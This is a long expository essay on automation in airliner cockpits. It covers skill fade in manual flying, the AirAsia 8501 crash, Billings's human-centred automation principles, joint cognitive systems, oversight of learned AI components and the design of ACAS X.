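Suppose crews mishandle a fault 2% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 60% of the time after a wrong one. To break even, the diagnosis has to be right 69% of the time for a confusing fault that 20% of crews would mishandle unaided, and 95% of the time for a clear one that only 5% would mishandle. The tool is most valuable for the confusing events, but those have the fewest examples to train on. The q in the formula is the accuracy on these events, which may be much lower than the average over all faults.

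A system that looks for one cause may also leave out a second problem. Shin tested this by giving language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a more dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, four models mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% to 53% of cases. They mentioned it in nearly all cases when asked to report everything significant. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a separate model with an open-ended instruction restored every omitted finding. This is a preprint by one author, with other language models as the judges, and a cockpit tool need not be a language model. But a design that asks only for the root cause risks the same omission. On a MAX, for example, a diagnosis of unreliable airspeed would have left the moving trim unexplained. An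 independent check for anything the diagnosis does not explain would be a simple precaution.

The diagnostic tool should also leave the original warnings in place. If it silenced a stall warning because of a wrong diagnosis, the crew would lose both the correct information and the means of noticing the error. Only a simple verified check, such as Boeing's monitors, should be able to silence a warning. Where several causes remain possible, the tool can list them and show an action that is safe for all of them, such as holding a known pitch and thrust.

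Showing the evidence next to a diagnosis should reduce the harm when the diagnosis is wrong. A pilot who sees "left angle of attack 59° above right" can check it against the displays in seconds. If that lowered b from 60% to 30%, the accuracy needed for the confusing fault would fall from 69% to 36%. Engineers can measure all three proportions in a simulator by giving some crews the correct diagnosis, some a deliberately wrong one and some none.

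## Manual flying skill: what fades, and what training restores

A tool that diagnoses faults for the crew would leave them less practised at diagnosing faults themselves, which they would still have to do whenever the tool failed. How much this matters depends on how quickly the skill fades, and some flying skills last much longer than others.

Flying an airliner by hand takes three kinds of skill. Hand control means moving the stick or column, pedals and thrust levers to get the path and speed the pilot wants. Instrument scanning means looking at attitude, speed, height and position often enough to notice a change. The third skill is mental work, such as knowing where the aircraft is on its route, what has to happen next and which display is wrong when two disagree.

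A 1971 experiment trained pilots to fly on instruments and then tested them after four months without flying. They kept most of their hand control and scanning but lost much of the mental skill. Unlike them, airline pilots today fly all the time, but they may go months without using a skill because the automation does the task for them.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US carriers in a full simulator at NASA for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, and all had learned to fly on basic instruments early in their careers. Only two said they still practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

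The pilots' hand control and scanning were mostly intact. On the arrival, they did not make significantly more errors by hand than with the autopilot. They flew the approach only by hand, and flying it without the flight director made no significant difference. The few who strayed far from the localizer or glide slope noticed quickly and broke off the approach. Speed control got worse during the missed approach, when many things change at once. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of the 32 speeds they were supposed to hold.

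The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to follow the route with radio beacons and a paper chart. Only one of the sixteen completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after the missed approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart. Nearly all of them still knew how to tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had lost the habit of checking where they were and what came next.

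The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have named them.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
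| All airspeed displays were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stick shaker |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they often did not go on to take the right action. In the airspeed case, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when the stick shaker first went off, unlike the pilot of Air France 447. But only five added thrust, and half set off the stick shaker at least four times, one of them 13 times. Most responded correctly to the warning but were slower to understand the fault.

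The study tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show that any pilot's skills had declined. The copilot was working for the researchers and was told not to point out anything odd, whereas a real colleague might have caught some of the errors.

Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight, against 7% when they flew by hand without a flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76). With only 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they work out each step as the computer does it. But the correlations may arise because weaker pilots pay less attention,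 and the researchers doubt whether people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

### How much recent practice matters

Other researchers have found more decline in hand control than Casner's team did. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. The studies' different ways of counting errors explain part of the difference. Casner's team ignored altitude errors under 300 feet, while a licence examiner allows about 100, so a pilot who strayed 200 feet would miss the licence standard without being marked down in Casner's study.

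Two larger studies examined what distinguishes rusty pilots from sharp ones. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. Each flew an approach and missed approach in a simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. All had just passed their licence check in the same simulator, but an examiner rated the hand flying of 22% of them as merely tolerable.

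Total flight hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance, but practice in the previous month did. Pilots had flown an average of three approaches mainly by hand in that month, and those who had flown more held their speed more steadily on the test approach (a correlation of −0.44 between manual approaches and speed variation). Recent practice therefore accounted for about a fifth of the differences in speed control. Ebbatson found significant relationships between practice and twelve of roughly 70 measures, where chance alone would have produced three or four. The data cannot show that practice caused the better flying, because pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often.

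Airline schedules offer a way around that problem, because long-haul pilots land much less often whether or not they like hand flying. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, compared 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline on an approach without autopilot or flight director. The short-haul pilots, who flew the Airbus A320, had made about 16 landings in the previous month, while the long-haul pilots, who flew the A340, had made two or three. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or time since flight school.

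*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reports that between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots were off the glide slope by about 0.17 dots on the instrument's scale, and long-haul pilots by 0.31 to 0.41. One dot is about 0.4°, so at a height of 500 feet these deviations are about 12 feet for short-haul pilots and 24 feet for long-haul pilots. Airlines usually accept up to one dot, so the average long-haul pilot was still well within limits.

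Haslbeck and colleagues also warn that the groups flew different aircraft. The A340 is less agile and approaches at 154 knots, compared with 137 for the other aircraft. These differences may explain some of the gap. A stronger test would have both groups fly the same type, or follow pilots as they move between fleets.

The studies suggest that hand control becomes less precise without recent practice but rarely fails completely. Navigation and fault diagnosis fail more often and more seriously, although the evidence for this comes mainly from Casner's study of 16 pilots and the 1971 experiment.

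### AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014 an Indonesia AirAsia A320 crashed into the sea between Surabaya and Singapore, killing all 162 people aboard. A cracked solder joint in the unit that limits rudder movement caused the same fault four times in 15 minutes. The unit had failed 23 times before that flight, according to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*.

The pilots cleared the first three cautions by following the ECAM instructions. After the fourth, the flight recorder shows a pattern like the one from three days earlier, when the captain had watched an engineer on the ground reset the circuit breakers of two computers that control the rudder limiter. The captain had asked whether he could do the same if the fault came back, and the engineer said he could whenever the ECAM instructed it. KNKT concluded that an interruption of power to these computers disconnected the autopilot and autothrust and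 put the aircraft into alternate law.

The rudder moved 2° to the left, and the aircraft rolled as far as 54°. Nobody moved a sidestick for nine seconds. The first officer then reduced the bank but mostly pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft climbed from 32,000 to 38,500 feet at up to 11,000 feet a minute. The stall warning began 34 seconds after the disconnection and sounded almost continuously until the recording ended more than three minutes later, while the first officer held the stick mostly fully back.

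On the way down, at about 29,000 feet, the wings were level and the nose was on the horizon. On the attitude display this looks much like cruise. The angle at which an aircraft climbs or descends is

γ = θ − α

where θ is the angle of the nose above the horizon and α is the angle of attack. With θ near 0° and α near 40°, the aircraft was falling along a path 40° below the horizon. A pilot could recognise the stall only by putting several cues together, such as the level nose, the low speed, the rapid loss of height and the warning. This is the kind of mental work that Casner's pilots found hard.

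The captain made two inputs of two seconds each, then began to use his stick continuously 45 seconds after the disconnection. AVweb reports that the first officer took the captain's order to "pull down" to mean pulling the stick. When both pilots on an Airbus move their sticks, the computers add the inputs together unless one pilot holds a button to take priority. The captain never took over control properly, and the conflicting inputs prevented a recovery.

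The captain was very experienced. He had 20,537 flight hours and had worked as a fighter pilot and flying instructor. He had trained in upset recovery (getting an aircraft back from an extreme attitude or a stall), but only on the Boeing 737. In his A320 training, he practised stall recovery in one simulator session. The first officer had 2,247 hours, most of them on the A320 with his first airline. Both had passed a proficiency check less than six weeks earlier.

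Those passes resemble Ebbatson's results, in which an examiner rated more than a fifth of the pilots as weak at hand flying right after they had passed a check. A check can confirm that a pilot handles the expected exercises without showing how he would handle a sudden roll at 32,000 feet. We also don't know how much either pilot's skill had faded, because nobody had measured it before the accident, and the first officer may never have learned it well. Casner's team found that hand control is durable, but they warn that this assumes pilots mastered it early, which future pilots may not do if training moves further toward automation.

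### What regulators now require

In 2013 a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry published a review of how crews manage an aircraft's flight path with automation. It recommended standards for keeping up manual skills, including opportunities for pilots to practise them. McKenney, a United Airlines captain who co-chaired the group, writes in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that skills once considered typical for a pilot now count as "basic or reversionary". Airlines may therefore come to treat them as a backup that needs little training. The FAA followed in 2022 with a non-binding advisory circular on flight path management, which encourages airlines to set policies for hand flying and to train it.

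US and EU rules now require airline pilots to train for upsets. After a Colgan Air turboprop stalled near Buffalo in 2009, the FAA issued a rule in 2013 that gave US airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in full stalls, upset recovery and hand flying with unreliable airspeed. Airlines do this training in simulators. Since December 2019, the European Union has also required new pilots to take a course with at least three hours of upset training in a real aeroplane before they qualify on their first multi-pilot airliner.

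A small aeroplane can produce a real upset with real forces, but it handles quite unlike an airliner, and pilots take the European course only once, at the start of their careers. A simulator reproduces an airliner's cockpit, and airlines can use it every year, but it is least accurate close to and beyond the stall.

One reason is that engineers have little flight data from far beyond the stall. A simulator uses a mathematical model to calculate how the aircraft moves, and engineers build that model mostly from flight tests. Test crews fly an airliner to the stall and a little past it, but they do not hold it at an angle of attack of 40°. A simulation of AirAsia 8501's descent would therefore depend heavily on estimates, and the simulated aircraft might recover more easily or less easily than the real one.

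The other reason is that a simulator cannot reproduce the motion for long. When a pilot pushes the nose down to recover from a stall, everyone aboard feels lighter. To make a pilot feel half his weight, a simulator would have to accelerate downward at 4.9 metres per second squared. It would drop about 2.5 metres in the first second and nearly 10 metres in two seconds, but the legs of a typical simulator extend by only a metre or two. Pilots therefore practise the push without the unpleasant sensation that might make them stop pushing.

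Neither problem affects the start of an upset much. In the first half-minute of the AirAsia 8501 upset, the aircraft was banked and climbing but had not stalled. Simulators reproduce this stage well, so they are better suited to teaching pilots to prevent a deep stall than to recover from one.

There is less evidence that upset training works in a real surprise than the rules might suggest. The best evidence is the small experiment by Landman and colleagues described earlier, in which varied practice helped pilots with a new problem. In Casner's study, however, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument indications in their regular training, and they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. The researchers suspect that this practice covers only a few familiar failures. If so, airlines should change the fault each time instead of repeating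 the same one more often.

### Which skills a learned tool would erode

The flight management computer is the nearest precedent for learned tools in the cockpit, because both take over mental work. Pilots who use a network to read a runway picture or diagnose a cascade will get less practice at doing it themselves, just as Casner's pilots got little practice at following a route. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can leave people with the hardest tasks and little practice at them.

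The analogy may understate the problem. If a flight management computer fails completely, the route disappears from the map, so the pilots know they must navigate. A learned tool can give a wrong answer that looks right, so its users need the fading skill to notice the error as well as correct it.

Pilots need to practise the tasks they must do when the learned function fails, and the safety case has to state what those tasks are. Other skills can be allowed to fade. For example, a pilot who can no longer navigate by radio beacon is in danger only if the flight management computers and the map displays all fail, which seldom happens. Practising everything that automation has taken over would also use up simulator time that crews need for more likely emergencies.

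An airline introducing a tool could measure the effect directly by giving it to half its pilots. It would test all of them without the tool, once before the introduction and again a year later, using different faults of similar difficulty. Comparing the two groups would separate the tool's effect from that of other changes during the year, such as new rosters or training. If 10% of pilots in the group without the tool mishandled a fault, and 20% in the group with it, the airline would need about 200 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large airline could manage this alone, and several smaller ones could do it together.

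### Practice as part of the system

The trials described earlier, in which crews face an unannounced failure of a learned function, measure the share q of crews who mishandle it. That share will grow as their last practice recedes. A simple model is

q(t) = q∞ − (q∞ − q₀)e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since practice, q₀ the share who fail just after practice, q∞ the share who fail after a very long time without it, and τ sets how fast the skill fades. The figures below assume that q₀ is 1%, q∞ is 20% and τ is 12 months. They are illustrative, because nobody has measured these values for a learned function.

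| Time between practice sessions | Average share of crews who fail | Share who fail just before the next session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| 12 months | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| 24 months | 11.8% | 17.4% |

If crews were tested straight after training, 1% would fail, but with yearly practice the actual average failure rate would be eight times as high. The manufacturer should therefore test crews who are due for their next session and use their failure rate in the safety case. If that rate is too high, the airline can hold sessions more often, or the designers can rely less on the pilots and more on conventional limits and monitors.

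The practice interval then becomes a condition of using the function, like the inspection interval for an engine part. Airlines already record flight data that would show how many approaches each pilot has flown by hand in the past month, so they could easily check manual practice. Practice in diagnosis needs simulator sessions with unfamiliar faults, and airlines would have to record crews' performance as well as their attendance. A pilot who falls behind should practise before using the function again.

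Hand flying on passenger flights has its own risks. Some of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed described a "catch 22". They might stray outside limits and add to their workload if they switched the automation off, but their skills would decay if they left it on. Clear rules would help, for example allowing practice in good weather with light traffic and a rested crew. This practice would not prepare pilots for an engine failure at night, so airlines would still need simulator training.

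If an airline cannot provide the practice, or measurements show that the practice is not working, the safety case should not rely on pilots to do that task. The function should then be used in flight only if it is safe without their help.

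## From Billings to joint cognitive systems: principles for sharing control

By the 1970s, researchers who studied how people work with machines had noticed that engineers had no clear rule for deciding which tasks pilots should keep. In 1976, Elwyn Edwards listed six problems with the design of aircraft automation. The first, as MITRE (2021) quotes it, was "unclear philosophies" about the partnership between people and machines. Over the next three decades, several researchers tried to develop a better philosophy.

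### Warnings from the early 1980s

By 1980, cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate almost any cockpit function. Wiener and Curry (1980) argued in *Flight-Deck Automation* that the question was therefore whether engineers should automate a function, no longer whether they could. Airlines had a strong reason to automate, because burning 3% less fuel could have raised one large US carrier's profits by 23%.

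Their clearest warning is an accident from March 1979. A Swift Aire Nord 262 had just taken off from Los Angeles when a hose broke in the device that detects engine failure. The device turned the right propeller's blades edge-on to the air, as it should when an engine fails, although the right engine was healthy. It was meant to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine, but the crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still producing thrust. The aircraft ditched in the Pacific, and people died.

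Wiener and Curry also distinguished two kinds of automation. A computer can control the aircraft while the pilot monitors it, or it can monitor the pilot, as a ground proximity warning does. Engineers can increase either kind without the other. The University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype that relies on the second kind, in which the pilot flies and the automation steps in when needed.

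*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer leaves the operator the tasks he cannot work out how to automate, along with the job of monitoring the automation. But experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

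Bainbridge's strongest argument is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no way to check those decisions as the computer makes them. She called checking them "an impossible task". She suggested that where operators must check decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even if another method would be more efficient.

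She also wanted automation to "fail obviously", and she rejected graceful degradation, by which she meant performance that declines without anyone noticing, as a goal for computers. Wiener and Curry describe a Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged so gently over the Atlantic that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. A system can lose function in small steps and still follow her advice if it announces each step.

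### Billings's principles

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA, set out to write the missing philosophy. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, starts from the fact that the pilot in command bears final responsibility for the flight. Seven principles follow:

1. The human operator must be in command.
2. To command effectively, the operator must be involved, with an active role in the flight.
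3. To be involved, the operator must be informed about the flight and the automation.
4. The operator must be able to monitor the automated systems.
5. The automated systems must therefore be predictable.
6. The automated systems must also be able to monitor the operator.
7. Each element of the system must have knowledge of the others' intent.

Besides citing the law, Billings argued that the pilot should keep the central role because people can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw. His example was the 1989 Sioux City accident, in which a DC-10's engine failed catastrophically. He admitted that many of his points were arguable. His principles are judgments based on accidents and long experience rather than on experiments.

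Billings's principles had a wide influence. He developed them in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996) and in his 1997 book *Aviation Automation*, which traces the problems with automation to complexity, coupling between systems, autonomy and opacity. By opacity he meant that conventional automation gave pilots too little information about what it was doing, although its designers could read every rule. The FAA's design standard *Automation* (2003) credits several of its rules to him, including one against automating something just because the technology exists.

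The 1996 FAA human factors team found evidence that pilots had trouble with the tasks automation gave them. Gawron reports that incorrect settings were a factor in 28% of the incident and accident reports the team reviewed, and a primary factor in three quarters of those. One crew missed an assigned altitude by 1,000 feet while the captain was busy programming the flight management computer. Such reports cannot show how often an error happens on ordinary flights, but they show where crews' attention was going.

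### One descent, analysed two ways

The older way of designing automation was to compare people with machines and give each task to whichever did it better. Engineers call this the Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, whose 1951 report listed what each does better. In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed analyzing the person and the machine as one system, an idea they developed in their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. They asked how well that system stays in control, meaning how well it reaches its goals when something disturbs it.

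The Strasbourg accident, in which an Air Inter crew apparently set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute instead of 3.3 degrees, shows the difference. One knob on the A320 set either the rate or the angle, depending on which mode the crew had selected with a button, and the window above it showed "−33" for the rate and "−3.3" for the angle. At a ground speed of 145 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree path descends about 850 feet a minute. At 3,300 feet a minute, it descends at nearly 13 degrees and is 500 feet too low within about 12 seconds.

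On a simple division of tasks, the pilot's job was to choose the descent and the autopilot's job was to fly it. The autopilot flew the selected rate accurately, so on this account the pilot failed, and the remedy is either more careful pilots or a computer that also chooses the descent.

Judging the crew and the autopilot as a pair means asking how they could together have discovered that they were flying the wrong descent. The autopilot had no information about the angle the crew wanted. The pilots could have seen the high descent rate on another display, but they were busy, and Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning. Other crews had made the same mistake. At Gatwick in 1988 an A320 in the wrong vertical mode nearly landed three miles short, and at San Diego in 1990 another pilot set 3,000 feet a minute instead of 3.0 degrees. The same error by three crews suggests a problem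 with the knob and its window, and Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of a descent rate.

The pair's performance can also get worse when the machine improves. If crews select a wrong descent on a fraction e of approaches and catch a fraction d of those errors in time, the rate of uncaught errors is

e × (1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that e is one in 10,000 and d is 90%, so one approach in 100,000 has an uncaught error. An automatic selection system then cuts e to one in 50,000, but crews check less often and d drops to 40%. The rate of uncaught errors is now 1.2 in 100,000, slightly worse than before, even though selection is five times as reliable. Comparing tasks one by one cannot reveal this effect.

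Designers who treat the crew and the automation as a joint system still have to divide tasks between them. The joint view gives designers a way to test a division, ideally in a simulator with real crews. It can also blur responsibility, since the manufacturer and the airline can both easily disown a fault attributed to the crew and the automation together.

### Do levels of automation help designers?

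Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale of automation in 1978. At the bottom the person does everything, in the middle the computer suggests an action and waits for approval, and at the top the computer acts without regard to the person. Billings drew a similar continuum from direct manual control to autonomous operation.

The scale has some predictive value. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people perform worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. The critics object that a single number leaves out what matters. A US Defense Science Board task force advised the military in 2012 to stop using levels of autonomy, partly because one system can work at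 several levels at once and switch between them during a mission.

MCAS shows the merits of both positions. It acted without telling the crew, which would put it near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and that alone should have prompted questions about leaving it out of the manual. The levels are therefore useful for a designer to consider first, but they make a poor specification because they don't cover how often a function may act, how far its movements add up or how many sensors it reads.

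### A tool or a teammate

Billings called automation a tool or resource, and he kept that description even for a machine with some capacity to learn. A 2004 paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues instead discussed how to make automation a "team player". A good team member is predictable to its partners, accepts direction and signals when it can no longer do its part. The autothrottle on Asiana 214 failed the last test, because the HOLD indication did not make clear to the crew that nothing was controlling speed.

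The two views agree on much of the design, since a well-made tool can also signal that it has stopped working. They differ on initiative and trust. A teammate may act without waiting for instructions, and people tend to expect a colleague's judgment and accountability from it. Billings doubted that pilots would extend this trust to a system that learns. He wrote that they put up with inexperienced copilots who change as they gain experience, but would probably have less confidence in a machine whose workings they understood less well. The FAA similarly objects to calling AI a "copilot" because AI cannot be responsible for anything. The team tests are worth applying to learned automation, but calling it a teammate encourages trust that it has not earned.

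### Who decides at the limits

The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which the pilot can push through, while Airbus aircraft have hard limits in normal law. On the A320, the hard limits are a bank of 67 degrees and a load of 2.5 times gravity with the flaps up.

Billings preferred soft limits. He cited a wide-body crew who needed an abrupt 50-degree bank to avoid a collision, and several crews who recovered their aircraft by pulling harder than the legal load limit, with some damage. The overloads are better evidence than the bank, which the A320's limit would have allowed. Airliner structures must withstand 1.5 times the limit load, or 3.75 times gravity, but an Airbus pilot in normal law cannot use the margin above the limit.

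The argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick fully back at once and get the most the aircraft can safely give. With soft limits, the pilot has to find that point by feel. Pilots can also break an aircraft, as in 2001, when an American Airlines A300 lost its fin over New York after the first officer moved the rudder hard from side to side. Comparing the two makers' accident rates will not show which kind of limit is safer, because such events are rare and the fleets differ in many other ways.

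However, a hard limit depends on accurate data, as the false angles of attack on Qantas 72 showed. A learned estimate is harder to verify than a sensor reading, so a network's output should not set a hard limit on the pilot. It could instead trigger a warning or make the controls heavier by an amount the pilot can overcome.

The makers also differ in what their controls let pilots feel. Billings noted in 1991 that the A320's two sidesticks are not connected and that its thrust levers do not move when the autothrust changes power. Airlines flying the A320 had not expressed concern, but he wanted continued scrutiny. In 2009, the unconnected sticks added to the crew's difficulties on Air France 447.

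### Restatements for artificial intelligence

In a 2023 paper, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, updated Bainbridge's work with five ironies of artificial intelligence. The first is that AI is still not very intelligent. The next three are that as AI becomes more capable and adaptive, people understand it less, get worse at compensating for its failings, and have more trouble seeing its limits and biases and therefore deciding when to use it. The fifth is that the more naturally AI communicates, the harder it is to judge whether it is trustworthy. The first has weakened since 2023, but the other four grow with capability. The fifth applies directly to cockpit assistants that speak in a fluent synthetic voice, but hardly at all to a camera network that outputs one number.

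*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots wrong outputs. In synergy, the person relies on the AI exactly when it is right, and the two together do better than either alone.

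The joint cognitive standard is also called synergy, which means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. Pairs often fall short of it. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Few of those tasks resembled flying, but the result is a reason to measure how pilots and automation perform together before claiming that a pilot adds safety.

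Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. They propose layers of oversight in which some people watch individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many uses and can have the system retrained, and others enforce the rules. Billings's principles mostly concern the people controlling a flight as it happens. If a camera network made a large error on 3 approaches in 10,000, a pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would meet one about every 17 years. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would have one about every three days, and its analysts could see what the errors had in common. Gaube and colleagues have not yet shown that their framework reduces harm.

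### Billings's principles and a learned component

**Command** still applies to machine learning. A pilot can switch off or overrule a network however it works inside, as long as the switch and the limits are conventional code. Automation can also deny pilots command without any learning. Billings complained in 1991 of engine controllers that cut an engine to idle after an overspeed without checking whether the other engines were running, and pilots could not disable the feature. Command becomes an illusion only where the pilot has no time to act or no basis for a decision.

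The requirement that automation **monitor the operator** also applies to machine learning, and learned systems may meet it better than written rules. Billings pointed out that crews had at least twice closed the fuel valves of both engines on a twin-engine aircraft in flight. A simple rule can catch that, but a network could also learn to detect subtler signs of trouble, such as a crew that has stopped looking at the speed. A false alert does little harm if such alerts are rare and the network cannot operate the controls.

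The principle of **involvement** needs rewording. Billings suggested that the automation could ask for the pilot's consent before acting, but he saw that consent might become perfunctory. Bainbridge had made a similar point about operators who write down readings without noticing what they are. Because a network's output may look right when it is wrong, the pilot needs a task that would expose an error. For example, the pilot could judge the aircraft's position against the centreline before the display shows the network's figure. This would also preserve some of the pilot's skill, but it would add work on the approach.

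For a neural network, the **information** principle should require the display to show what the network is controlling, which conditions its designers tested, and how far current conditions differ from them. A trained pilot can largely predict what a conventional autopilot will do from its mode and target, but can predict nothing from a network's weights.

Billings's principle that pilots must be able to **monitor** the automation applies only partly to machine learning. He wanted pilots to have data on the health of both hardware and software, and many critical systems of his day compared two or three computers doing the same job. Three copies of one network will all give the same wrong answer, so pilots need a separate source to check the result against, such as the view ahead or satellite position. If an airline uses the network because the pilot cannot see the runway, and there is no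 other source, the pilot faces Bainbridge's impossible task. The principle cannot be met in that case, and a conventional monitor has to check the network instead.

Present networks also cannot fully meet Billings's demand for **predictability**. He asked that pilots know a system's normal behaviour and the whole range of behaviour its design allows, so that they could treat anything else as a fault. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can list what it will do with every input, though engineers can make the limits around it predictable. Billings thought that decision-making systems should probably not adapt, because adapting would make them less predictable. Freezing the weights meets that concern during a flight, but retraining brings it back, because a pilot who has learned how one version behaves may later meet another with the same name and display.

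Knowledge of **intent** is the hardest to provide. Engineers train a network to reduce its average error, which does not tell a crew what target the network is working toward on a particular approach. If the crew selects a target and the network only computes how to reach it, that target can serve as a statement of intent that both pilots can read. A policy that turns flight data straight into control movements has no such target to display. Giving a network knowledge of the pilots' intent is no easier. Billings noted that the MD-11 already inferred its pilots' intent in certain phases of flight and adjusted the aircraft accordingly. A network doing the same could infer the wrong intent in ways that no manual describes. Until designers can do better, the principle should require both the crew and the automation to declare their targets, and a learned function that cannot display its target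 should advise the crew without moving a control.

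## Predictability or explanation: what pilots need from a learned system

Airliners already carry equipment that works only if pilots follow its advice. When two aircraft are about to pass dangerously close, a collision-avoidance computer in each one issues an instruction to climb or descend, and the pilots fly the maneuver. Pilots who doubt the instruction may hesitate or do something else. Designers can reduce that doubt by making the advice easier to predict or by explaining it.

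Predictability is how well a pilot can foresee what the system will do next, while an explanation is an account of why it acted as it did. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes explanation, which concerns why, from transparency, which concerns what the system is doing now and will do shortly. It treats both as ways of making behaviour predictable. They often are, but a system can offer explanations and still be unpredictable, or be predictable without them.

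The older collision-avoidance system, TCAS, is fairly predictable but hard to explain. Pilots learn when to expect its orders and how to fly them, although only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode" behind it, as one specialist told the Flight Safety Foundation. A system could also give a true explanation after every order, such as "the other aircraft began to descend", even though the pilot had no idea ten seconds earlier which way the order would go. Engineers could explain every rule behind the 777's HOLD mode, yet it surprised an experienced FAA test pilot.

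An explanation of a neural network may also be false. Some common methods colour the parts of a picture that supposedly drove the network's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that some of these methods produced nearly the same coloured pictures as before. Those pictures could not have shown what the network had learned.

### A score for predictability

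Predictability is fairly easy to measure. An experimenter freezes a simulated flight, shows a trained pilot only what the cockpit display would show, and asks what the system will do in the next few seconds. The score is the share of correct predictions over many such situations.

The plain share of correct predictions is misleading if the system does nothing most of the time. Suppose a pilot sees 300 encounters with other aircraft. The equipment issues no order in 240 of them, orders a climb in 30 and orders a descent in 30.

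| | Correct on "no order" | Correct on "climb" | Correct on "descend" | Plain share | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot who always answers "no order" | 240 of 240 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 80% | 33% |
| Pilot who has learned the system | 228 of 240 | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 90% | 78% |

The first pilot knows nothing about the system and scores 80%. Averaging the scores for the three kinds of situation gives a fairer result. The experiment also needs many examples of the rare kinds, because 21 correct answers out of 30 are consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 51% to 85%.

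A sensible pass mark is the score the same pilots get on equipment they already fly with. If they score lower on the new system, it will surprise them more often than the old equipment did.

However, pilots cannot treat every surprise as a fault. If they correctly predict the system's behavior in 95% of situations and it malfunctions in one of 10,000, they will see about 500 harmless surprises for each real malfunction. Predictability helps a crew catch errors only if it is very high or if the pilots have a second source to check the system against.

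### How ACAS X computes its orders

TCAS follows rules that people wrote, based mainly on the time left before two aircraft meet. It calculates this time by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds. When the time falls below a limit of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft are also too close in height, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb, climb". A traffic advisory normally comes first, to make the crew look for the other aircraft.

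The designers of ACAS X, its successor, wrote down what they wanted to avoid and let a computer work out when to speak up. They gave a near collision a high cost, an advisory a low one, and a reversal from climb to descend an extra one. They also built a model of how aircraft are likely to move over the next second. The cost of taking action a in situation s is then

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

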